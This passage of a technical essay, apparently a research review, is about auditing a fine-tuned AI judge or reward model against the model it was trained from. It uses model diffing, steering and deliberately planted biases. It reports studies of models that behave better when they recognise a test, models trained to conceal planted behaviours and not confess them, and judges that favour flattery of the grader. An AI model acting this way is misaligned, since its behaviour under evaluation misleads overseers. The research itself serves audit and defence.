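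In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches more directly, testing a method based on sparse autoencoders against one in which a language model describes how two models behave differently. After some improvements, the language-model method performed about as well and typically found more abstract differences in behaviour. So the developer should also give her judge and its predecessor the same answers to grade, and have a language model summarize how their verdicts differ. This takes much less compute than training a crosscoder, but it only works if the predecessor can grade too, and it can reveal only biases that the chosen answers bring out.

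*AuditBench* also shows how much the agent's success depends on the way a behaviour was trained into the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. The hardest models had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A fine-tuned judge learns from examples of good and bad verdicts, which resemble the conversations more than the documents. But nobody trains a judge to conceal a liking for flattery, so it may be easier to catch than these models. The agent reliably found flattery just by chatting, although it found deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 attempts.

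### Diffs in developers' own audits

Anthropic has used a form of model diffing before releasing commercial models. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a public report on the model's testing, describes what the company believes was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot from late in training and checked that it still fitted other snapshots. They then ranked latents by how much their average activation had risen between an early snapshot and the final model. The GPT-4o persona study used essentially the same method, but in this case nobody had planted a disposition in the model.

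On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activations had risen most. In one set of tests, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the rise. The rise suggested that the model had become more inclined to treat such scenarios as artificial. But the same top ten included latents for word fragments and for colons in a data format, so someone had to decide which latents mattered.

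The researchers tested their interpretation by steering the model. In 100 artificial scenarios, the unmodified model took no harmful actions and said in more than 80 percent of cases that it might be in a test. Suppressing directions related to fiction and testing made it say so less often, and for some of these directions the rate of harmful actions rose to as much as 8 or 9 percent. Suppressing ten random latents at the same strength produced no harmful actions. So part of the model's good behaviour in these tests depended on recognizing them as tests. Even its highest rate of harmful actions was no worse than that of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which was about 11 percent. In another set of tests, on financial crimes, suppression produced no harmful actions.

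This is probably the best example of a diff contributing to a real audit. The diff led to a specific hypothesis, which an experiment then supported. The researchers had also noticed the model mentioning tests increasingly often during training, so the discovery didn't come from internals alone. Without an independent record of what training instilled, there is no way to tell what the ranking missed. Anthropic reports finding no latents for deception or secrecy, and adds that the experiments were "far from airtight".

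The results also depended on the text. The two snapshots hardly differed on ordinary documents. They differed a lot on random chat questions, but mostly in latents for conversation format. On prompts designed to test sycophancy, latents for factual explanation had become more active, which matched the model's less sycophantic behaviour. A developer who compared her judge with its predecessor on random text might therefore miss a change that could appear on a set of flattering answers.

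The card describes another comparison that requires no dictionary. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a number called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the old and new models' logits:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

If a token's logit rose from 1.0 to 1.5 between the models, setting $\alpha = 1$ raises it to 2.0. This is meant to make rare new habits common enough to notice. The amplified model recognized tests more often and earlier in its answers. It was also blunter, sometimes opening with an offer of a "reality check" when a user got facts wrong, which suggests that training against sycophancy could go too far. A developer could use the same method to amplify the difference between a judge that writes verdicts and its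 predecessor, and see which answers the judge begins to favour.

Anthropic used the same kind of ranking in the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, with less definite results. Latents for storytelling had become more active on the tests of harmful behaviour, and several latents for harmful content had become less active. Anthropic says that the significance is unclear, and that the model may increasingly have treated the scenarios as stories. The company also tracked a hand-picked set of latents during part of the training and saw no substantial rise in those for deception or awareness of being tested. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

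## What does training a model into an evaluator change inside it?

Tests on planted behaviours give the developer an idea of how well the methods work, but not of what judge training does to a model. *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) provides the closest direct evidence of that. It compares a judge called Themis with its base model, Llama-3-8B. Themis reads a news article and a summary of it, then rates the summary from 1 to 5. Vasava and Jiang traced how an error in the summary affects one layer after another until it changes the rating. They did not use a crosscoder or a sparse autoencoder.

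### Tracing an error to the rating

The researchers had GPT-4o insert a single error into each summary. Four of the eight kinds of error, such as a wrong tense or a misspelling, make a summary less readable. The other four, such as a swapped name or a reversed meaning, make it less accurate. Each corrupted summary has a clean version that is identical except for the error.

They then ran the judge on the corrupted summary, but replaced the output of one component with what the same component had produced on the clean summary. If the original rating comes back, that component was carrying information about the error. They measured how much of it came back:

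$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Here $X$ is the logit of the rating the judge gives the clean summary minus the logit of the rating it gives the corrupted one. Suppose the two ratings are 4 and 2, and $X$ is 3 on the clean summary and −1 on the corrupted one. If restoring one component raises $X$ from −1 to 0, the effect is 1/4.

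The two main components of each layer are attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then processes each token separately. The most informative experiments restored a component only at the last token of the prompt, just before the judge gives its rating. In Themis, attention in layers 13 to 15 brings information about the error to this token. The MLPs in the later layers turn that information into a rating, with the largest effect in the last of the 32 layers.

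To find out where in the model the rating forms, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the last token's activations after a given layer, as if there were no more layers. In Themis, the five possible ratings have almost no probability up to about layer 22. Their probability rises most steeply at layer 26, whatever the kind of error. The steepest rise was also at layer 26 when the researchers repeated the test on much shorter summaries of BBC articles.

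### What the base model already did

Vasava and Jiang repeated the tracing and the logit lens on Llama-3-8B, with the same kinds of error and articles from the same source.

| At the last token | Llama-3-8B | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Where attention brings in the error | Around layer 13 | Layers 13 to 15 |
| Average effect of MLPs below layer 15 | 0.056 | 0.010 |
| Average effect of MLPs from layer 15 up | 0.131 | 0.125 or 0.151 |
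| Layer where the rating forms | 28 | 26 |

The base model already sent information about errors along much the same route as the judge. Judge training made the lower MLPs matter less at the last token and made the rating form two layers earlier. Vasava and Jiang conclude that fine-tuning reshapes a process the base model already has.

The paper also reports that the upper MLPs contribute about equally in both models, but this is less certain because it gives two averages for Themis, 0.125 in the comparison and 0.151 in the detailed results. The 0.125 is identical to the result for swapped names alone, while the results for all eight kinds of error average 0.151. If 0.151 is correct, judge training also increased the upper MLPs' contribution by roughly 15 percent.

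The fall from 0.056 to 0.010 is much larger, though the base model's figures are noisy. With three random samples of summaries, the standard errors for individual kinds of error were 13 to 40 percent of the values. The two averages also come from different sets of summaries, because the researchers kept only pairs in which the error changed the rating. That left 1,927 pairs for the base model's logit lens and 1,361 for Themis. The analysis therefore omits errors that a judge overlooks, which would matter most to someone looking for its blind spots.

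The comparison with a base model covers only one judge, Themis. The researchers also traced errors through Prometheus, a judge built on Mistral-7B, but they didn't run its base model. Prometheus has a similar route to Themis and forms its rating at layer 25, but its last-layer MLP pushes against the clean rating, while the one in Themis pushes strongly toward it. Without results from Mistral-7B, there is no way to know whether judge training caused this difference.

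Llama-3-8B is also a base model, whereas the developer's predecessor is a chat model. Training a base model to answer any instruction with a single digit might make the digit appear at an earlier layer, even if the training had nothing to do with quality. Comparing Themis with a chat version of Llama-3-8B would help separate this effect from that of learning to judge quality. The logit lens can also miss a rating that a middle layer represents differently from the last layer, so part of the two-layer shift could come from a change in that representation.

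### What a crosscoder might have missed

Themis's lower MLPs contribute less than those of the model it was trained from, and its rating appears sooner. Neither change is a new concept, so a list of judge-only latents might leave out both.

A crosscoder's results would probably depend on the layer it was trained on. Researchers usually choose the middle layer, which in this model is about ten layers before the rating forms. At layer 27, a crosscoder might find a latent for "rating 2" in Themis and little sign of it in the base model. The latent would then look judge-only, although the base model forms its rating one layer later. The weaker lower MLPs might appear as a latent with a shorter direction in Themis, which a reader looking for additions would skip. These predictions are untested, since the study did not include a crosscoder.

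The study also provides little information about dispositions. Themis typically gives a 2 for swapped names and reversed meanings, a 4 for wrong tenses and a 3 for the other errors. The developer would want to compare this ranking of errors with the predecessor's, but Vasava and Jiang report it only for the two judges. They also found that about 30 percent of the attention units that affect Themis's rating are in layers 10 and 11, but they did not test whether the same is true of the base model.

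They suggest that someone could reproduce a judge's behaviour by making the two changes directly in the base model, without full fine-tuning. If weakening the lower MLPs in Llama-3-8B made its ratings resemble Themis's, that change would explain part of what judge training does. Until someone tests this, the change could equally be a side effect.

### Reward models examined alone

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to evaluators, but have not compared the evaluators with the models they were trained from. In *SAFER*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small Llama 3.2 chat models into reward models, using about 102,000 pairs of answers labelled for safety. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the reward models' activations, taken three quarters of the way through the layers.

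To find the latents that matter for safety, they compared how active each one was on preferred and rejected answers:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here $h_i^+$ is the latent's total strength on the preferred answers and $h_i^-$ is its total on the rejected ones, counting only the last token of each sentence. The constant $C$ keeps rarely active latents from getting extreme scores. For example, if $h_i^+$ is 100, $h_i^-$ is 300 and $C$ is 100, the score is −0.4. The researchers took the latents with the largest positive and negative scores, asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant each was to safety, and kept 32 that got the highest rating.

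The top latent is active on harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. Its positive score (0.59) means it is more active on the answers people preferred, presumably because those answers name the harm to refuse or criticize it. A reviewer who saw only the label might conclude that the reward model rewards harmful content.

The researchers used the latents to find the 4 percent of training pairs that looked least helpful for safety. When they removed those pairs and retrained the larger model, its safety score on RewardBench rose from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing random pairs didn't help. This suggests that the latents track something in the data that matters for safety, but the researchers didn't steer the model with them, so it isn't clear whether they cause the reward model's scores.

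The origin of the latents is also unclear. The Llama models had already been through chat training, which usually teaches a model to recognize and refuse harmful requests, so they may have had a latent for harmful content before they were trained as reward models. Running the original chat models through the same autoencoder would have given some indication, although an autoencoder trained only on the reward model might describe the chat model poorly.

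Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the dictionary into the reward model itself. They train an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model before any reward training, then remove all the layers above it. The reward is a weighted sum of the latents' strengths on the last token:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. In this design, which they call SARM, anyone can look up what the model rewards. A latent for ethical considerations has a positive weight, and a latent for harmful advice has a negative one. If a flattery latent had a large positive weight, the developer would see the bias written down as a number. When the researchers changed the weight of one latent related to safety, the scores of good answers to safety questions rose, while other scores hardly moved.

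SARM still doesn't show what training changed. Its reward weights are all new, because the original model produced no reward. Reward training keeps the autoencoder's encoder fixed but changes the layers below it, so an old latent could become active on new kinds of text without the reward weights revealing it. Zhang and colleagues labelled the latents after training, so they can't tell whether the same labels would have applied before.

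The SARM results suggest that a reward model can rely on concepts learned before reward training. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above all the other models in the comparison, several of which were larger. When the researchers replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. The pretrained directions were evidently useful for judging answers, though the retrained lower layers may also have given some of them a new use.

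### Directions for bias in prompted judges

A model can also be a biased judge without being trained as one. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven general-purpose models that they had only prompted to score answers from 1 to 10. They added irrelevant cues to 4,500 answers without changing the factual content. When they appended a note saying that 87 percent of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful, Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by 1.56 points on average. A note saying that 92 percent had found it helpful also lowered the score, by a little under half a point.

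In three open models, the researchers recorded the last token's activations on each answer with and without the cue. The difference between the two gives a direction for that kind of bias. They fitted the directions on cases where the cue had moved the score by at least two points. Adding the direction to the activations for an answer without the cue changed the score much as the cue did. Subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue brought the score back close to normal. A random direction of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect.

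A direction fitted on lowered scores might just represent "give a lower score", so the researchers also tried replacing the direction for one bias with the direction for another. The swapped direction had less than half the effect of the right one, but about three to four times the effect of a random direction. So each direction seems to contain something specific to its cue and something the biases share, which could well include a general push on the score.

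The directions also helped to predict which answers' scores a cue would lower. On three benchmarks not used in the fitting, a simple predictor based on the directions reached 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read the text.

These results all come from models that were prompted to judge. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so there is no separate earlier model to compare them with. The study therefore doesn't show whether training a judge strengthens these directions, weakens them or adds others. But it does show that a model can have scoring biases before anyone trains it to judge, so the developer's judge may have inherited some from her chat model.

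### How many new latents to expect

The number of new latents may depend on the kind of training. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the same base models in two ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce complete solutions written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was correct.

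They compared the results with a crosscoder for three models, in which each latent has one strength and three directions. For the supervised model, a latent's share is

$$m_i^S = \frac{\|d_i^S\|}{\|d_i^O\| + \|d_i^S\| + \|d_i^R\|}$$

where $O$ stands for the original model, $S$ for the supervised one and $R$ for the one trained by reinforcement. Here length means the sum of the absolute values in the direction. With lengths of 0.2, 1.6 and 0.2, the supervised model's share is 0.8. A latent that all three use equally has a share of one third in each.

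Most latents were shared, but supervised fine-tuning produced many that were largely specific to the supervised model. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer of these and mostly changed how strongly the model used existing latents. The pattern was the same when training started from a Llama chat model, which is closer to the developer's situation.

Shi and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of training, but the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, could also explain some of it. It was 50 times higher in supervised fine-tuning. The crosscoders also used an L1 penalty, which can make an amplified concept look new. When Minder and colleagues checked an L1 crosscoder on a small Qwen reasoning model, 58 of its 59 exclusive latents were falsely identified as exclusive. Shi and colleagues don't report a similar check, or how many exclusive latents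 they found, so their evidence that supervised training changed the model more is stronger than their evidence that it created many new concepts.

To test whether reinforcement learning relied on existing latents, researchers selected questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforced model got right. They found 50 latents in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one that were consistently more active on these questions after training. Setting these latents to zero in the reinforced models made 14 to 46 percent of the correct answers wrong. Increasing their activation in the original models corrected 12.5 to 56 percent of the wrong answers.

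The second result is weaker than it looks. When a model has got a multiple-choice question wrong, any change that makes it pick a different answer has a fair chance of making it pick the right one. The researchers don't report what happens when they raise random latents, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to chance.

None of these models was a judge, and judges learn in several ways. A judge that learns to imitate a stronger model's critiques is trained much like the supervised model here. A reward model's training is also supervised, but its labels show only which answer in each pair people preferred. That signal is closer to the sparse one in reinforcement learning, so a reward model may need fewer new latents. If so, the developer, who trained her judge on preference pairs, should expect most of the changes to involve existing latents. The SARM results are consistent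 with this, as is Themis's use of a route that its base model already had.

### The gap in the evidence

None of the crosscoder comparisons described so far, including those by Jiralerspong and Bricken and in *Delta-Crosscoder*, compares a judge with the model it was trained from. Among studies of judges, the tracing of Themis had a base model for comparison but no dictionary of concepts, while the reward-model studies had a dictionary but made no such comparison.

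The work on emergent misalignment also does not show whether training a judge on wrong verdicts damages it as broadly as training a chat model on bad advice does. Training a judge to prefer the worse of two answers might make it rely more on a malicious character it had already learned, or it might just teach the judge a bad grading rule.

Li and colleagues reversed the labels on a small share of their safety pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. The models became worse at judging safety but stayed about as good at judging ordinary chat, so the damage was fairly narrow by this measure. Researchers usually test for emergent misalignment by looking for malicious answers in text, but a reward model outputs only a number. Li and colleagues didn't compare the damaged models' internals with those of the original chat models, which might have shown whether a malicious character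 had become more active.

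## How would one audit a judge against its predecessor, step by step?

The developer could combine the published methods into a single audit of her judge. She would train a second judge for comparison, look for latents that changed only in the first, and test whether those latents affect the score. Researchers have used these steps separately, mostly on chat models, but nobody appears to have reported the whole procedure on a judge.

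Suppose the developer's judge rates answers from 1 to 10. Without her knowledge, it has learned to favour answers that praise the grader, with remarks such as "an expert reviewer like you will see the point".

### A control judge

The auditor first trains a control judge from the same predecessor, with the same prompt format and training settings, on data she has reason to believe is sound. She will later subtract the control's shifts from the judge's, as Vetter and colleagues did with their reference models.

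If she trained the control only on mathematics problems with checkable answers, latents for cooking or law could survive the subtraction simply because the control never graded answers on those topics. It would be better to train it on the same answers as the judge, but with grades from different people, for instance specialists who check each claim. She should also train a second control with a different random seed. The two controls will differ a little by chance, so she should disregard a difference of about that size between the judge and a control.

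### The same text for all three models

The auditor then runs the same text through the predecessor, the judge and the control. This text should include complete grading prompts as well as ordinary web pages and conversations. If the judge generates its verdict as text, she stops recording just before it, so that all three models have processed the same tokens.

The grading template, meaning the instructions and markers repeated in every prompt, will dominate a simple comparison. Suppose a prompt has 400 tokens, 300 of them from the template. A latent active at strength 2 on every template token averages 1.5 over the prompt, while one active at the same strength on a ten-token compliment averages 0.05. Excluding the template doesn't fully solve this, since Vetter and colleagues excluded the system prompt and still found mostly latents for format or single tokens.

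She should keep the template, though, because some of the judge's new latents may be active mainly on its markers, as in chat models. She can average each latent separately over the template, the answer and the last token before the rating, where Xu and colleagues recorded their judges' activations. If a latent has also become more active on the ordinary text, such as web pages, the judge's familiarity with the template can't fully explain the increase.

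### Which layers to compare

Most crosscoder studies examine one middle layer, but the rating in Themis forms around layer 26 of 32. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) looked for the corresponding point in two reward models by applying each model's final scoring step to the activations after every layer and recording where the gap between the preferred and rejected answers first reached half its final size. In Skywork-Reward, this happened about 90 percent of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, which combines scores for 19 separate objectives, the average was between 64 and 78 percent, depending on the kind of comparison.

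Some biases are easier to find near the input. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared latents on 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and the other in plain text. The latents most sensitive to Markdown were mostly in layers 1 to 3. Setting ten such latents to zero made six reward models better at choosing a plain correct answer over a well-formatted wrong one, by 7.3 points on average. They became 5.1 points worse when the correct answer was also the better formatted one, as expected when a shortcut is removed. The developer should therefore compare at least an early layer, a middle one and one just before the rating forms.

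The late layers probably need a new dictionary. Sun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that another team had trained on the original Llama model. These reproduced the reward models' activations well up to layer 9, but the error grew by orders of magnitude in later layers. Sun and colleagues think this is because reward training changed the later layers more. To be safe, the developer can train her dictionaries on activations from all three models and check the reconstruction error for each.

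### Three lists of changed latents

The auditor trains two dictionaries at each layer. One is a crosscoder for the judge, the predecessor and the control. It gives a list of judge-only latents, whose directions are long in the judge and short in the other two models. If the list is empty, she can try the extra loss term that *Delta-Crosscoder* uses to bring out small changes.

To see shifts in activation, which a crosscoder can't show, she also needs an ordinary sparse autoencoder that she applies to each model separately. This gives her a list of latents that are more active in the judge than in the predecessor, and another of latents that are less active. In the invented case, four latents have these average strengths:

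| Latent | Predecessor | Judge | Control | Judge minus predecessor | Judge minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating format | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 0.05 |
| Praise of the grader | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Unsupported claims | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Polite phrasing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

Before the control's change is subtracted, the latent for the rating format looks like the biggest change. The control learned the same format, so only 0.05 remains after the subtraction. The latent for praise of the grader hardly rose in the control, so 0.65 remains. Extra praise in the prompts can't explain this rise, since all three models received the same text.

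The latent for unsupported claims has weakened, so the judge may have stopped marking such claims down.

The last row shows why the developer should keep the predecessor's averages, even though they cancel out of the subtraction. The latent for polite phrasing has the same remainder as the one for praise, 0.65, but it hasn't changed in the judge and has a remainder only because the control's training weakened it.

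### Checking the labels

The name "praise of the grader" is still a guess, even if a language model chose it, as Claude Opus 4.1 did for Jiralerspong and Bricken.

Such guesses can easily go wrong with latents that seem to distinguish good answers from bad ones. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning. They selected the latents that individually separated the two groups, and the groups formed clean clusters on these latents, which could have been mistaken for latents for good reasoning.

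But the groups also differed in simpler ways. The typical high-reward solution had 1,211 words, while the typical low-reward one had 453. The final answer was in a box in 99 percent of the high-reward solutions and 69 percent of the others. Length, the presence of a box and whether the reasoning section was properly closed together separated the groups with a score of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier based on words and phrases scored about 0.83, or 0.75 on solutions held out from its training.

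Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the latents mostly reflect whether a solution is complete. That may be too specific, because the classifier did about as well after they removed digits and answer formatting from the text. A safer conclusion is that the wording and form of the solutions were enough to separate the groups, so the latents need not represent reasoning. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no latents that separated the groups, which suggests that the original autoencoder was partly fitted to this particular set. The experiment was small, with one run of each kind.

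A judge's training data also sorts answers into better and worse, so its latents can be mislabelled in the same way. In the invented case, answers that praise the grader might also tend to be long. The developer can write four versions of each answer, short and long, with and without praise, and record the latent's activation on each. If the latent is active on long answers without praise and inactive on short answers with praise, she has mislabelled it.

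### Steering and the change in score

Steering is easier to evaluate in a judge than in a chat model because the judge outputs a score, so nobody has to decide whether a reply counts as misaligned. The developer writes pairs of answers that are identical except for a sentence praising the grader. She then adds the latent's direction to the judge's activations while it reads the versions without the praise. The mean score for these versions rises from 6.1 to 7.4. A random direction of the same length raises it only to 6.2.

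The result depends on how strongly the auditor steers. Xu and colleagues increased the strength only while at least 93 percent of the outputs were valid scores and the ranking of the answers stayed roughly the same. The strengths they chose ranged from about 2 to 76, depending on the bias and the layer, so one setting won't suit every latent. The auditor also needs a grading prompt that leaves room for scores to rise or fall. With a lenient prompt, GPT-4.1 gave an average of about 8.5 out of 10, so the effect of a latent that raised scores would have been hard to detect. A strict prompt lowered the average to 5.3.

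A random direction is an easy comparison to beat, because it probably doesn't correspond to anything the judge represents. Vetter and colleagues used a harder comparison, a random choice from the most shifted latents. If several unrelated latents from the developer's lists also raised the score by a point, the praise latent would not be special.

Even a clear result would establish only that this direction can raise the judge's score. Xu and colleagues call this "interventional sufficiency" and claim no more for their own directions. The judge might still not reward praise in real answers. Nadaf's results for Skywork-Reward hint that a direction can raise the score even if the model doesn't favor answers that show the matching trait. Of six concepts he tested, steering with the agreement direction raised the reward most, yet the model scored sycophantic answers lower than plain ones in a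 small test with two pairs.

The developer should therefore also score both versions of each answer without steering. If the judge gives the version with praise a higher score, she can subtract the latent's direction and see whether the gap closes. She should leave the rest of the activations unchanged. Sun and colleagues replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer, before they had set any latent to zero.

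The auditor would also still not know what the training had changed. Suppose steering the control with the same direction also raises its scores from 6.1 to 7.4. Then both judges give higher scores for praise whenever the latent is active, and the developer's judge differs only in how readily the latent activates.

### A reward model's scoring head

A judge that writes its verdict uses the same kind of output layer as its predecessor. In a reward model, developers replace that layer with a scoring head, a new list of weights $w$ that turns the last token's final activations $h$ into a single number:

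$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

The predecessor has no scoring head, so it offers no baseline for the head's weights. A diff of the activations would show no change if a latent for praise had the same direction and strength in the predecessor, the reward model and the control, but the latent could still have opposite effects on the score in the reward model and the control because their heads weight it differently.

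The developer therefore has to examine the head directly. If a dictionary describes the final activations as a sum of latents with strengths $f_i$ and directions $d_i$, the reward splits up in the same way:

$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + \text{constant}$$

The product $w \cdot d_i$ is the number of points the head adds per unit of latent $i$. If it is 0.3 for praise and the latent has strength 2 on some answer, praise adds 0.6 points. Nadaf builds his software around this decomposition. *IR³* (2026) uses it to break down each answer's score, and trains the dictionary to be especially accurate along $w$ so that reconstruction error affects the score as little as possible. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by attaching the head directly to the latents.

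The control judge also has a head, so the developer can compare the points each head gives for praise. The two sets of scores must first be on a common scale. In Nadaf's tests, the scores of preferred and rejected answers differed by roughly 4 to 10 points in Skywork-Reward and by at most 0.1 in ArmoRM.

Apart from a normalization step, the calculation is accurate for the final activations. Earlier latents also act through later layers, which can amplify or cancel their effect. Nadaf measured how much each of the model's 64 attention and MLP components contributed directly to the reward, and how much the reward changed when he replaced the component's output with its output from the rejected answer. Direct contributions were a poor guide to these changes. The correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.26 in Skywork-Reward and was close to zero in ArmoRM.

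He ran this test on only one pair of answers per category. The two measures can also disagree harmlessly, because a component that adds the same amount to both answers' rewards makes no difference when swapped. But the results are a good reason not to treat a latent's direct contribution as a substitute for steering.

### Planting a known bias

The developer can test whether the procedure would catch a real bias by planting one in a copy of the judge and seeing whether auditors who haven't been told about it find it. For instance, she could add training pairs in which the answer with an invented citation always wins.

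She should mix these pairs into the judge's full training data and train the copy on the mixture, starting from the predecessor. Fine-tuning the finished judge on the biased pairs alone would be quicker, but such narrow training tends to leave a trace that is unrealistically easy to read. The auditors should know only that they are looking for scoring biases. Some of their copies should have no planted bias, so they can't assume there is one to find.

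Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that researchers should check such a copy in three ways before relying on it. It should show the planted behaviour when it is supposed to and not otherwise. It should keep the original model's general abilities. Its outputs and activations should look natural, without an obvious trace of the training. A copy of the judge should therefore favour invented citations, score other answers normally and agree with human raters about as often as before.

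Researchers found that these checks affect what an audit seems to show. They retrained 80 small models that another team had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. Each was retrained from the same starting point, using pairs of better and worse responses. The originals had reached only 86 percent of the base model's score on a test of chat quality, and retraining recovered much of the loss. The more a model's abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule.

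In a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens worked better on models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These are only correlations, but they suggest that a damaged copy can make a method look worse than it is.

If planting the bias damages the copy, Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend averaging its weights with those of the original model:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

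This is the planted copy when $q = 1$ and the original when $q = 0$. The developer would use her finished judge as the original. She could also lower $q$ in steps, confirm each time that the bias still affects the scores, and note how weak the bias is when the auditors stop finding it.

The developer will need several planted biases, because she will adjust the layers, prompts and steering strength as she learns what works. She should use some biases to make these adjustments and different ones to test the procedure, since settings tuned to find invented citations may not work for praise. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing their auditing tools.

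## How much does a diff with no alarming features tell us?

Suppose the developer reads the lists of changed latents, steers the suspicious ones, and finds that none of them moves the scores in a way that worries her. This clean diff is evidence that the judge is sound only if a judge with a bad disposition would have been less likely to produce it than a sound one. If nearly every judge would pass the audit, whether sound or not, then passing is almost no evidence of soundness.

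### Updating on a clean diff

How much she learns depends on two rates. The detection rate $d$ is the share of bad judges for which the audit raises an alarm, so the miss rate is $1 - d$. The false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of sound judges for which it raises an alarm. Both rates describe the whole audit, including the person who reads the lists and decides what to follow up.

The odds of a bad judge are the probability that the judge is bad divided by the probability that it is sound. By Bayes' rule, a clean diff changes them as follows:

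$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1 - d}{1 - f}$$

For example, suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 judges like hers have a bad disposition, so her starting probability is 10 percent. If the audit flags half of the bad judges and none of the sound ones, 50 bad judges and 900 sound ones pass. The probability that a judge with a clean diff is bad is therefore 50/950, or 5.3 percent.

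The 10 percent is an assumption, since nobody appears to have measured how often judge training goes wrong. A developer who started at 30 percent would still be at 17.6 percent after the same clean diff.

False alarms waste time, and they also make a clean diff less informative. Suppose the audit catches 74 of the 100 bad judges. With no false alarms, 26 bad judges and 900 sound ones pass, so a judge with a clean diff has a 2.8 percent chance of being bad. If half of the sound judges also set off an alarm, only 450 of them pass, and the chance rises to 5.5 percent. If the audit flags bad and sound judges at the same rate ($d = f$), a clean diff leaves the chance at 10 percent, the same as before the audit.

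If $f$ were higher than $d$, as could happen with a careless audit, a clean diff would be a bad sign. When Claude screened Bricken and colleagues' most rotated latents, it flagged a larger share in the control model than in the model with the planted behaviour. These are shares of latents, not of models, but someone who raised the alarm based on that screen alone could have done worse than chance.

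Steering removes many false alarms, at some risk of dismissing a real one. *Delta-Crosscoder* tested three latents for each model, and usually only the highest-ranked had a systematic effect on the planted behaviour. An auditor will therefore dismiss most of the latents she examines even when the judge is bad.

### What ten successes in ten tests imply

*Delta-Crosscoder* also has the best published count, with ten planted behaviours found in ten models. This doesn't mean that the miss rate is zero. If the method misses a share $m$ of bad models, the probability of ten successes in a row is $(1 - m)^{10}$. This falls to 5 percent when

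$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

A method that misses about one bad model in four would still have a 5 percent chance of a perfect score, so at 95 percent confidence the test is compatible with any miss rate up to about 26 percent. With that miss rate and no false alarms, the developer's 10 percent falls to 2.8 percent.

The calculation overstates the evidence by treating the ten models as independent tests. Six of them have emergent misalignment, and the ten represent only four kinds of planted behaviour. Four successes in four tests would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 53 percent, which would leave the developer's estimate at 5.5 percent.

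More tests would narrow this down slowly. To get from 10 percent to 1 percent, she needs a miss rate of at most 9 percent, and showing that with the same confidence takes 32 successes in a row.

A larger problem is that the bound applies only to dispositions like the ones in the test. The developer is worried about something nobody planted, and there are several reasons to expect a higher miss rate for that:

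- Researchers keep a planted model for testing only if it clearly shows the behaviour. A judge's real bias might be worth half a point on a ten-point scale.
- The *Delta-Crosscoder* models had narrow fine-tuning and at most 9 billion parameters. Minder and colleagues, who also worked with small models, say they can't make definitive claims about the latents one would find in larger ones.
- The researchers knew what they had planted, whereas the developer wouldn't know what to look for.
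- The dictionary may not have learned the difference yet. On synthetic data, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that every kind of crosscoder they tested learned the concepts exclusive to one model later in training than the shared ones. If a developer stops training early to save money, she may get a short list for that reason alone.

The result also depends on what counts as an alarm. With the activation difference lens and five prompts, an agent found at least the general topic of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of models, but gave a much more specific answer for only 30 percent. If the general topic were enough to raise an alarm, a clean result would lower the developer's estimate from 10 percent to 1.0 percent. If she needed the specific answer, her estimate would fall only to 7.2 percent. The second figure seems closer to the truth for a judge, because the general topic of its training is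 grading, which would not raise an alarm.

### Dispositions the judge inherited

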